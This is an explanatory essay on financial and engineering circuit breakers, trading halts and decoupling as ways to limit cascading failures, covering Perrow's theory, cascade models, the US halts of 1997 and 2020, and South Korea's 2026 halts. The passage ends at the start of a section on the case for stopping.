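# Circuit breakers, trading halts and deliberate decoupling as limits on the worst accidents

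## What does it mean to loosen a system and cut off its worst accidents?

An electrical circuit breaker is a switch that opens automatically when too much current flows through a wire. Part of a house loses power, but the wiring does not catch fire. After the crash of 1987, stock exchanges borrowed the name for rules that stop trading when prices fall too far, and programmers later used it for software that stops sending requests to a failing server. Power grids have relays that cut off whole districts, or split the network into pieces, when supply no longer matches demand. In each case, a sensor or program measures some quantity, such as a current, a price or the number of unanswered requests. When that quantity crosses a set threshold, a rule stops or slows activity without waiting for a person to decide.

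Circuit breakers, trading halts and deliberate decoupling are meant to keep a local failure from becoming a general one. Using them means that some trades are lost, some homes go dark and some requests are refused, and it is not obvious that society always gets the intended protection in return. A halt might prevent a disaster, delay it or make it worse. Telling which requires a theory of how failures spread and a way to describe the worst losses. Machine-learning researchers also use "circuit breaker" for a training method that interrupts a model as it begins to produce harmful output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method.

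### Normal accidents

Much of the theory goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of a reactor core melted. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the four produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

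Perrow drew two ideas from this, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that no designer expected and no operator can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when a failure in one part quickly reaches others because there is little slack, delay or separation between them. A system can have one property without the other. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so people can understand what has gone wrong but can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. When a system has both properties, small failures combine in surprising ways and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal". They may be very rare, but they are inherent in the system's design, so more careful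 staff will not eliminate them.

The label covers fewer disasters than people often assume. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, attributed Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima to bad management, and said that complexity and coupling contributed but were not the cause. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) still cites Perrow for the claim that catastrophe is built into complex, tightly coupled systems. It argues that AI developers have come to treat breaches of safety norms as normal because no disaster has followed so far.

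Coupling is usually easier to change than complexity. Complexity often comes with the job a system does, and by definition nobody has a full list of the interactions that need removing. Designers can add slack without such a list. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of lifeboats, which a ship can carry without anyone having predicted every way it might sink. Perrow likewise described a network of modules as "equally complex" but less tightly coupled, because a failure in one module does not spread to the rest. In air traffic control, the standard example, controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before two planes collide.

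Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic in concluding that some systems were too dangerous to build. They reply that this follows only if redundancy (adding spare parts and backup devices) is the engineer's sole remedy. Redundancy adds complexity, but decoupling often reduces it. The two sides are closer than the argument suggests, since Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, also recommended splitting systems into units joined by monitored links, and accepted that this would be less efficient. The inefficiency matters because people mostly build tightly coupled systems on purpose, to get more output from less slack.

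*Fighting Demons* (Bookstaber, 2008), testimony to the US Congress, applies the idea to finance. It defines a tightly coupled process as one that moves from stage to stage with no opportunity to intervene, and proposes circuit breakers to create that opportunity in a crisis. It also warns that extra layers of regulation can add to the complexity that caused the trouble. Physical safeguards carry the same risk. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A circuit breaker is also an added component, so it can fail or interact with the others.

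### Three things a safeguard can do to the worst losses

Risk analysts describe rare disasters with an exceedance curve, also called a frequency-severity curve. The horizontal axis shows the size of a loss, and the height of the curve shows the probability of a loss at least that large. In the 1960s, nuclear engineers introduced the version that measures losses in deaths, according to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*.

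In a small example from TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a plant can have one of two accidents in a year. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 1 in 100, and the other kills 100 and has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least 10 deaths is then 0.011, the chance of at least 100 is 0.001, and the curve ends at 100 deaths. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 a year, half from each accident.

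A safeguard that makes the larger accident ten times rarer lowers expected deaths to 0.11 a year, but the curve still ends at 100 deaths. This is thinning, in which large events become less frequent but remain possible. A safeguard that instead limits the larger accident to 30 deaths, without changing its frequency, lowers expected deaths to 0.13 a year, and the curve ends at 30. This is truncation, a fall in the largest possible loss. Thinning gives a slightly lower average here, but truncation is better for someone who cannot survive a loss of 100. The remaining possibility is postponement, in which this year's curve improves because the loss has moved to a later year, perhaps becoming larger.

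Civil nuclear power looks like a worrying case of thinning. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents and found that the rate per reactor had fallen since the 1970s. Among accidents costing more than $20 million, the median loss dropped from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million after. But the tail of the distribution, its rare and very large losses, grew heavier over the same period. On their fitted curve, a loss ten times as large is only about three and a half times as rare, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of all the damage in the database. Fuller reporting of small accidents may explain some of the fall in the median, but reporting is a less plausible explanation for Fukushima's share of the damage.

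Putting out a forest fire can postpone the damage, because it leaves fuel on the ground for a later fire. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this familiar effect from a second one that needs no build-up of fuel. Crews can extinguish mild fires but not the fiercest, so the fires that remain are the extreme ones. In the paper's simulations of maximum suppression, the largest 1 percent of fires burned 91 percent of the total area, against 4 percent with no suppression. Suppression still reduced the total area burned. A policy that concentrated on the more intense fires, within the range crews could control, generally made the remaining fires less severe. Circuit breakers could have a similar problem if they reliably stop ordinary disturbances but fail in an extraordinary one.

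### A cascade in numbers

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each one helps to cause the next. The simplest model is a branching process, which works like a family tree. Let *n* be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) uses this quantity, under the letter λ, to measure how readily power outages spread. One initial failure causes *n* more on average, those cause *n*² more, and so on. As long as *n* is below 1, the average total is

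1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1/(1 − *n*).

When *n*, the rate of spread, is 0.9, the average cascade has 10 failures. Cutting *n* by 11 percent, to 0.8, halves the average to 5. When *n* is above 1, the average has no finite value, and some cascades grow until nothing is left to fail.

The effect on large cascades is stronger. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard result that the size beyond which cascades become sharply rarer grows as 1/(1 − *n*)². Lowering *n* from 0.9 to 0.8 divides that size by four. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent chance events, about 1 cascade in 60 reaches 100 failures when *n* is 0.9, and about 1 in 700 when *n* is 0.8. This makes large cascades much rarer but does not cap their size. In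 a system of 1,000 components, an unlucky cascade could still take down all 1,000.

Kornbluth and colleagues found much the same in simulated power grids. They applied the industry's standard rule, that a grid must survive the loss of any single line, and then removed two lines at random. Only about 3 percent of these trials caused further overloads, but a few of those still ended in very large blackouts. In a model of the western US grid, the size of the typical largest blackout also depended on timing. It took out about 40 percent of lines when all overloaded lines failed together, and about 6 percent when they failed one at a time and the current could redistribute after each break.

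Separation, by contrast, truncates the possible losses. If the 1,000 components are divided into ten groups of 100 with no path between them, a failure that starts in one group can destroy at most 100 components, whatever *n* is. This limit depends on the separation holding, and it does not protect against a common shock, a single cause that strikes many parts at once without having to spread. A flood, a faulty software update or an error in an AI model that all ten groups use could still destroy all 1,000. The date change of the year 2000 could have been such a shock, since computers everywhere had the same flaw. Perrow noted that the failures that did occur stayed isolated, partly because of years of repairs and partly because the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

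Permanent separation also has a drawback, because connected neighbours can absorb each other's excess load. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) modelled two networks and varied the number of links between them. Raising the share of nodes with a link from almost zero to 7.5 percent reduced by 70 percent the risk that a cascade would cover more than half of one network. Beyond a certain point more links raised that risk again, and they made larger cascades possible across the combined system. Ten sealed groups might therefore lose a whole group more often than ten connected ones, but a spreading failure could never take all ten. One compromise is to keep the links in normal times and cut them in an emergency, provided the cut comes soon enough.

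### Pausing, slowing and separating

Most of the tools do one of three jobs. Some pause activity, as a trading halt does. Some slow it, as a rate limit does by capping how many orders or requests a participant may send in a given time. Others divide the system, either by splitting it into parts or by cutting off some users so that the rest keep their service.

In the branching model, slowing lowers *n*, or at least gives operators time to lower it, and separating caps how much can spread. A pause does neither by itself, so its value depends on what people do with the time. Kodres writes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that during a market pause, for example, traders can reconsider their orders, new buyers may appear, and clearing houses, the firms that guarantee trades, can check their members' credit and collect more collateral. If nobody uses the pause in such ways, the fall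 may resume when trading does.

Four tests make it possible to compare tools as different as a stock exchange rule and a relay in a substation.

- What does it limit? A cap on the speed of trading is not a cap on losses, and a limit on each participant is not a limit on all of them together.
- How fast does it act? The relevant comparison is with the escape time, the time between the start of a dangerous change and the point after which intervention cannot prevent the harm. A rule that fires in one second is fast for a flood and useless for a fault that does its damage in a tenth of one.
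- What escapes it? Activity may move to a place the rule does not cover, or a common shock may hit every part at once.
- What does it cost when it fires? The bill includes false trips, when the rule fires and no dangerous event was under way. A high bill also tempts operators to raise the threshold or switch the rule off.

### Why success is hard to prove

If prices steady when trading halts after a steep fall, the halt may have stopped a panic, or the selling may have been finished anyway. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can observe the same market on the same day without the halt. Kodres faced this problem with the US halts of March 2020, and added that breakers trigger so rarely that researchers have had to rely on theoretical models. MIT Sloan describes one such model, by Chen and co-authors, who isolated the effect of a breaker by comparing outcomes in two settings. The result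 is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how traders behave. Wildfire researchers have the same difficulty. Kreider and colleagues used simulation because people put out at least some fires in almost every landscape.

Counting disasters before and after a reform does not solve the problem, because the largest events are so rare. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, reports that a large war began about every six years from 1823 to 1939 and about every thirteen years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which nothing changed, and about 62 percent of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the later period, so the longer gap between wars does not establish the change that many scholars infer after the Second World War. The calm would have to last roughly another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance. A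 decade or two without a great crash is much weaker evidence that a trading rule works.

A system can also seem safe because it has been lucky. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. They didn't become catastrophes because other conditions, such as the wrong wind or a crowded neighbourhood, were absent. If a safeguard had been introduced during those years, people might have credited it with preventing a catastrophe.

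*The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades* (2017) notes that preventing frequent cascades can inadvertently make rare, very large ones more likely. Suppressing small events can therefore reduce the number of incidents while the danger grows, so a falling count is weak and possibly misleading evidence about the risk of the worst accidents.

It is easier to show that a failure cannot spread from one group of components to another than to show that a rule has halved the frequency of disasters. An engineer can check the first claim by disconnecting the link between the groups and testing whether anything gets through, while checking the second takes many disasters or a very long wait. The engineer's test does not cover shocks that hit both groups at once, however, and the link may still fail to disconnect when it is needed.

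## Have market-wide trading halts stopped crashes?

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. No rule existed to stop trading across the whole market. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that the disorder had itself acted as a set of improvised circuit breakers, because the market had reached the limits of its capacity to absorb orders. The task force wanted planned, coordinated halts in place of "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) reproduces that passage and includes a history of the rules that followed.

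By Brady's argument, a planned halt is worthwhile if trading would otherwise break down in a less orderly way, even if the halt doesn't make the crash smaller.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, approved the first rule a year to the day after the crash. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12 percent, would stop trading for one hour, and a fall of 400 points, about 19 percent, would stop it for two. Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, cites the original filing for the rule's purpose, which was to give traders time to learn of a large price move and respond to it, and to let buying and selling come back into balance.

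Investors also need time to make payments. An investor who has bought shares with borrowed money must put up more cash, or margin, when prices fall. If the cash arrives too late, the broker sells the shares, which pushes the price down and leaves other borrowers owing more margin. A pause that lets the cash arrive in time could slow this cascade, lowering *n* in the branching model. A pause could also give slower buyers time to enter, such as a pension fund whose managers must agree before it buys.

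### The false trip of 1997

The rule's first activation was an embarrassment. Its thresholds were set in points, so as share prices rose, a smaller percentage fall could trigger a halt. By January 1997, the 250-point trigger was less than 4 percent of the Dow. The exchanges had already cut the halts to 30 and 60 minutes, and that month they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points. But the Dow kept climbing, so the new triggers also shrank as a percentage of the index.

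On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, triggering a trading halt at 2:36 p.m., when the index was down only 4.54 percent. Trading resumed at 3:06. The index dropped another 200 points and set off a second halt at 3:30, which closed the market for the day because so little of the session remained. The total loss was 554 points, or 7.2 percent.

SEC staff later found that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign of a shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The first halt was therefore a false trip, and it may also have done harm. The Dow had taken about five hours of trading to fall the first 350 points, but it fell the next 200 in 24 minutes. The MWCB Working Group reports a common view that traders sold faster after the reopening because a second trigger was close and would end the day's trading. This would be an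 example of the magnet effect, in which prices fall faster because traders expect a halt. However, selling could have been speeding up for other reasons, and one afternoon is too little evidence to identify the cause.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the triggers far apart, at 10, 20 and 30 percent. Even the lowest was too high to stop trading in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent in minutes. The present rule, from 2012, is a compromise between the 1998 triggers and the ones they replaced.

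### How the US rule works now

1. The reference price is the previous day's close of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Before the market opens, a central data processor calculates the values that lie 7, 13 and 20 percent below it.
2. From 9:30 a.m. the company that runs the index publishes a new value every second, and the processor compares it with the three thresholds.
3. A fall of 7 percent (Level 1) or 13 percent (Level 2) before 3:25 p.m. stops all trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes. Each level can fire only once a day. From 3:25 p.m. onwards neither applies, and trading runs on to the 4 p.m. close.
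4. A fall of 20 percent (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day.
5. During a 15-minute halt, exchanges accept and cancel orders but do not match buyers with sellers. Each share then restarts with an auction on the exchange that lists it.

The auction gathers all waiting orders and executes them together at one price. Connault gives an example from 9 March 2020, just before trading resumed in a large technology fund. The highest bid was $205 and the lowest offer was $187, orders that the exchange would match at once in normal trading. About 25,000 shares stood on each side of $193, so supply roughly met demand at that price.

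The rule also depends on companies other than the stock exchanges. One company calculates the S&P 500. It does so at three data centres, but the working group called the lack of a fully independent backup a single point of failure, and the company has said it intends to arrange one. In 2020, staff at CME in Chicago, where futures on the index trade, halted them by hand after hearing of the stock market halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which roughly 4,400 futures and options contracts changed hands.

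### March 2020

The working group counted only 16 days since 1962 when the S&P 500 fell 7 percent from the previous day's close to the day's low. Four of them came within ten days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and each of those four falls set off a Level 1 halt.

| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Recovered to −5.5%, then fell | −8.01% | −7.6% |
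| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Reopened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | −9.83% | −5.2% |

On all four days the index fell further after the halt, and on three of them it closed below its level at the halt. It never reached the 13 percent threshold, though on 16 March it came within a percentage point.

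Three of these halts came late, because the bad news had arrived overnight or over a weekend and index futures had already dropped by their 5 percent overnight limit before the share market opened. On 9 March a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 7 percent by about 9:10 a.m., twenty minutes before the rule came into force for the day. After the opening, the official index took another four minutes to fall that far, because it uses the previous day's closing price for any share that has not yet traded. Connault calculates that an index using current prices would have triggered the halt one second after the opening. On 16 March the official index did trigger a halt one second after the opening, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions. For those shares, the halt served more to delay the start of trading by 15 minutes than to interrupt a panic.

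The halt on 18 March is a better test of what a pause can do, because prices had been falling for about two hours before it. After the halt they fell further, to almost 10 percent below the previous close, and then recovered about half the loss. The day can therefore be cited as evidence either for or against halts.

### Two studies by the exchanges

The exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, carried out a review at the SEC's request. Their advisers came from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu, all large investors or trading firms. The group compared the four halt days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the other trading days between 24 February and 1 May.

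It concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as a normal January opening, so buyers and sellers had not left the market. Each share may trade only within a moving price band, and after reopening, shares hit the upper limit of their bands more often than the lower one.

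The main evidence that the halts calmed the market is that quoted prices moved less from second to second once trading resumed. In the group's detailed analysis, these movements fell to about the level of other days in that turbulent spring, and only exchange-traded funds came close to January's calm. The group's list of conclusions says the whole market returned to January levels, which is a stronger claim than its analysis supports. A more basic problem is that three of the halts came in the first few minutes of trading, which the group described as often the most volatile of the day, and prices usually settle after that even without a halt. Comparing the halt days with other days only partly addresses this, because those other days did not begin with a 7 percent fall.

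*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* describes a second study, by a team led by Pedro Gurrola-Perez at the World Federation of Exchanges, the global trade association for exchanges. The team used detailed records of trades and quotes for companies just inside and just outside the S&P 500. On average, returns steadied after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Traders also held back from aggressive orders just before a halt, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts.

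The study compares companies inside and outside the index and finds no significant difference between them. Because a market-wide halt stops trading in both groups, this comparison tests only whether index membership mattered, not how the shares would have behaved had trading continued. To assess the halt itself, the study can only compare trading before and after it, the same weakness as in the exchanges' review.

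However, the federation also found that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share. This may be because market-wide halts occur in worse conditions, or because halting all trading at once itself discourages these firms.

Both studies come from organisations that run the halts or represent those who do. Their data are still worth using, and few outsiders could have assembled them, but in concluding that the halts "worked as intended" these organisations are judging their own or their members' work. The phrase also covers both the claim that trading stopped and restarted smoothly, which is well supported, and the claim that the halts reduced the fall, for which there is little evidence.

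### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has since had many more cases. The Korea Exchange has separate circuit breakers for its main market, tracked by the KOSPI index, and for a smaller market with many technology companies, tracked by the KOSDAQ. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), a fall of 8 percent from the previous close stops trading for 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute single-price auction. A fall of 15 percent triggers another halt and auction, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Unlike in the United States, the index has to stay below the threshold for a full minute, which filters out momentary dips but slows the response.

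A milder rule, the "sidecar", pauses only program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once. It takes effect when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, stay down at least 5 percent for a minute, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The pause lasts five minutes. A matching rule applies when prices rise sharply.

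The circuit breaker that halted KOSPI trading on 6 November appears to have been the eleventh of 2026, the count 윤 (2026) gives in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*. Yonhap called it the tenth in a report that The Korea Herald published as *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Yonhap had numbered the 13 July halt as the seventh and the 29 July halt as the eighth, apparently leaving out one on 28 July.

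The eleven halts by 6 November were on the KOSPI alone. *“4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카* (문, 2026) used exchange data to report nine KOSPI halts and four KOSDAQ halts by 29 July, so the two markets together had at least 15 by 6 November. The KOSPI breaker had fired only six times in the 27 years between the rule's introduction in December 1998 and the end of 2025.

News about technology companies, or changes in investors' mood towards them, triggered most of the halts. The Korea Times, in *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), linked the halt of 8 June to a slump in US chip shares and a strong US jobs report, which raised fears of higher interest rates. The halt of 23 June came as investors took profits in chip makers, according to 뉴스토마토's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커…올해 네번째 발동* (2026). The halt of 13 July followed new strikes between the United States and Iran, as The Korea Times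 reported in *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). At the end of July investors were worried about oil prices, interest rates and how much technology companies were spending on AI.

The November halt followed the US midterm elections, after which investors feared tighter rules for AI data centres. The S&P 500 had fallen 4.36 percent overnight, too little to halt trading in New York, and the selling spread to Seoul the next morning. *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (Xinhua, 2026) and *66개종목 연중 최저가·코스피 이틀간 11% 폭락…숫자로 본 증시급락(종합)* (파이낸셜뉴스, 2026) cover that day's trading in Seoul. Closing figures for the June and July halts come from *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커* (김, 2026), *코스피·코스닥, 또 동반 서킷브레이커…이틀째 거래 중단* (뉴스토마토, 2026) and 문. The table lists eight of the eleven KOSPI halts. A dash means that these reports, some published during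 the trading day, give no figure.

| Date (2026) | Time of halt | KOSPI at halt | KOSPI at close | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Soon after opening | Down over 8% | – | The Korea Times |
| 23 June | 2:33 p.m. | −8.07% | About −10% | 뉴스토마토; 김 |
| 26 June | About 12:10 p.m. | Down over 8% | Down 5–6% | The Korea Times; 김 |
| 13 July | About 1:28 p.m. | Down over 8% | – | The Korea Times |
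| 28 July | By 10:16 a.m. | −8.04% | −10.84% | Xinhua; 뉴스토마토 |
| 29 July | 12:32 p.m. | −8.02% | −5.98% | 뉴스토마토; 문 |
| 15 October | – | Down at least 8% | −7.57% | 파이낸셜뉴스 |
| 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | −8.55% | −6.02% | Xinhua; 파이낸셜뉴스 |

Of the six Korean days with a known close, the index finished above its level at the halt on four and below it on two. In the United States in March 2020, the index finished above that level on one day and below it on three. The combined split of five and five is what would be expected if halts had no effect and prices afterwards were as likely to rise as to fall. Ten days are far too few to prove that halts do nothing, and a halt might have limited further losses without producing a recovery. But these results do not show that prices usually recover after a halt.

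Of the falls in the table, the one on 23 June looks most like a passing panic, so it is a good test of whether a pause can stop an overreaction. The KOSPI tripped the breaker with less than an hour of trading left, then fell further after the 20-minute halt and finished about 10 percent down. It recovered only after the overnight close and was back above 9,000 within two days, although by 26 June it was falling again.

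On 6 November the KOSPI opened 2.24 percent down, and the breaker fired three minutes and 33 seconds later. Since the index had to stay below the threshold for a minute first, it must have crossed 8 percent within about two and a half minutes of the opening. The sidecar, which is meant to act earlier and more gently, did not fire until 9:34, just as normal trading was due to resume after the halt and the auction. With the market already down so far, its 5 percent threshold was almost certain to be met.

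Sidecars had become routine by then. The KOSPI had 43 by 29 July, 23 for falls and 20 for rises, and one fired on 14 of the first 20 trading days in July. A rule that interrupts trading on most days is no longer limited to emergencies. The exchange could raise the threshold, as US exchanges did after 1997, but the rule would then fire later in a real crisis.

A fall in just two companies can also halt a whole market. At the peak in June, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix made up 57 percent of the KOSPI's value, so a fall of about 14 percent in those two shares would have been enough to reach the 8 percent threshold with every other share unchanged. The selling on 6 November was broad, with 760 shares down on the main market and 131 up. The possibility still matters when judging the harm a halt does, because a halt stops people from trading companies that have nothing to do with the news.

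### When the news is real

The price of a share is partly an estimate of what a company will earn. If a pandemic closes shops, or a government seems likely to restrict data centres, that estimate may need to fall, and a trading halt cannot change those facts. But a halt might prevent the extra fall caused by forced sales, a lack of buyers and fear.

The benefit of a pause depends on how much of the fall is self-reinforcing. Suppose the news justifies a fall of 6 percent, and each percentage point of decline forces enough selling to cause another 0.4 points. The total fall is then 6/(1 − 0.4), or 10 percent. A pause that halves this effect reduces the total to 6/(1 − 0.2), or 7.5 percent, and one that prevents all the forced selling reduces it to 6 percent. Neither the US nor the Korean figures separate the self-reinforcing part of a fall from the rest.

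With this kind of protection, fewer bad days would turn into disastrous ones. The evidence is equally compatible with some effect and with none. In March 2020 the S&P 500 never went from a 7 percent fall to a 13 percent one, and none of the Korean falls in the table reached the 15 percent stage. But most falls of 7 or 8 percent would probably have stopped short of those levels without a halt.

Truncation would require a ceiling on losses, and only the 20 percent rule comes close to providing one. On the day of the 1987 crash, it would have closed the US market before the Dow had fallen 22.6 percent. None of the halts described here reached that stage, so the ceiling remains untested. It would also apply only to a single day, because the reference price resets each morning to the latest close and the index can fall another 20 percent from there.

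The last week of July in Seoul is a mild example. The KOSPI fell 10.84 percent on the 28th and 5.98 percent on the 29th, and the circuit breaker halted trading on both days. The combined fall of 16 percent exceeded the second threshold, but the second-stage halt was never close to triggering because the exchange measured each day's fall separately.

The daily limits mattered even less over a longer period. The total value of companies on the main Korean market peaked at 7,450 trillion won on 22 June and had fallen 44 percent, to 4,175 trillion, by 6 November. The breaker fired eight times in between. On the morning of 23 November, as sidecars fired for a second session running, the KOSPI stood at 4,211, more than 14 percent below its level during the halt of 6 November. The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares retreat over 6% on revived AI uncertainties* (2026) reported another steep fall on the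 25th. A market can fall this far without ever losing 8 percent in a day, and no further circuit breaker had been reported by then.

The clearest effect of a halt is therefore delay, usually of minutes. Delay is still useful if people use the time, and during the US halt of 9 March 2020 Connault noticed sudden mass cancellations of orders that looked like the work of people rather than programs. But the four US halts of 2020 lasted one hour in total, and the Federal Reserve's large interventions that month, an interest rate cut on Sunday 15 March and a lending facility on Tuesday 17 March, both came on days without a halt. There is also no good evidence that the delay made the eventual losses larger, in the way that putting out small forest fires can make later ones worse. The 1997 halt is the one case where that seems plausible, and its thresholds were badly set.

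The US halts of 2020 did well when judged by Brady's narrower aim. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped together and resumed through auctions. The market had no such procedure in 1987, and by 2020 it had not used the procedure for more than 22 years.

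## Does the prospect of a halt speed up the fall?

Traders may have sold faster after the first halt of October 1997 because they expected a second. Traders can sell for that reason without panicking or making a mistake. Suppose a fund must raise cash by this evening, and the market is just above a threshold that would close it until tomorrow. Selling everything at once would get the fund a price about 0.5 percent worse than selling slowly. If the market closes before the fund has sold, the fund has to borrow overnight and risk a lower price in the morning, which it expects to cost 3 percent. Selling at once is then better if the chance of a closure exceeds 0.5/3, or one in six.

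The sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, so a second fund that would have waited sells now. This is the magnet effect. In the branching model, *n* would rise as the price neared the threshold, so a rule meant to interrupt a cascade would contribute to one.

The standard model of this idea comes from Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). The traders in the model have no special information and need to trade for reasons of their own. They would spread their orders over two periods if there were no breaker, but when the price is close to a breaker's threshold, a halt might keep them from trading in the second period, so they move more of their trading into the first. This makes prices swing more and the breaker more likely to trigger.

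Subrahmanyam then added a smaller "satellite" market that closes at the same time as the main one. As traders move to the satellite, price swings and trading activity fall in the main market and rise in the satellite. An exchange that watched only the main market could mistake the smaller price swings for calm.

### Why borrowers sell first

The traders in Subrahmanyam's model had to trade whatever happened. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) showed that investors who are free to wait can produce the same rush. The argument is easiest to follow through the numerical example in a draft of the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017).

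Two groups trade a single stock, which stands for the whole market, over one day. The optimists, who are right, start with 90 percent of the wealth. The pessimists expect the company's payout to grow 2 percentage points a day more slowly. Because the groups disagree, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares, and the pessimists bet on a fall. News typically moves the value of the payout by 3 percent over the day. If the price drops 5 percent from its opening level, the market closes for the rest of the day.

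An investor who has borrowed to buy shares needs to be able to sell as prices fall, or the debt may exceed the value of the shares. Nobody can sell once the market closes, so the optimists, who have borrowed, pay off all their debt by then. Only the pessimists are left to buy the shares they sell, so the price must fall until the pessimists are willing to put all their own money into shares. At the threshold, the pessimists alone set the price, although they own only a small part of the wealth.

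Well above the threshold, the price is close to the optimists' valuation. As it falls toward the threshold, it has to move to the pessimists' valuation, which adds to the effect of any bad news. A quarter of the way through the day, the breaker lowers the price by up to 1.2 percent, and volatility at the threshold reaches 6 percent a day, almost double its level without a breaker. Three-quarters of the way through, when a closure would be shorter, the breaker lowers the price by at most 0.3 percent and volatility peaks at 4.5 percent. The jump in volatility is larger when the pessimists are poorer, because the price starts nearer the optimists' valuation and has further to fall.

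Chen and colleagues defined the magnet effect as the difference a circuit breaker makes to the probability that a price at a given distance from the threshold will reach it within 10, 30 or 90 minutes. In their calculations, the breaker raised this probability. The increase grew as the price approached the threshold, then vanished when the price was so close that it was almost certain to reach the threshold with or without a breaker.

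In the same example, the breaker made days with a price range above 6.5 percent rarer and days with a range between 4.5 and 6.5 percent more common. A breaker can therefore speed up a fall and still make the largest one-day falls less likely. However, the model covers only one day, so it cannot show whether the rest of the fall would come the next morning.

These results depend on how much borrowers fear a closure. In the main version, the payout could in principle lose almost all its value while the market was shut, so the optimists kept no debt. The 2017 draft also includes a version in which the payout could lose at most about half its value in a day. The results were similar when the optimists held 30 or 60 percent of the wealth, but reversed at 90 percent, where the breaker raised prices and made them less volatile. A short halt should pull the price down much less than a day-long one,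 because the two groups' valuations differ by 2 percent over a full day but by less than 0.1 percent over 15 minutes of a US trading day.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how the team tested the theory using records of trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp drops became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading volume went up. These results fit the model, but they also fit ordinary panic, since a market close to the threshold has already fallen a long way. The market reached a threshold only four times in those years, all in March 2020.

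A halt can do good overall even if it has a magnet effect. In the published version of their paper, Chen and colleagues found that this depends on why people trade. If they trade mostly to share risk, for instance by selling shares to someone better able to bear a loss, a halt blocks useful trades and lowers welfare. If they trade mostly on mistaken beliefs, a halt can raise welfare by stopping them from losing more money.

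### The case for stopping

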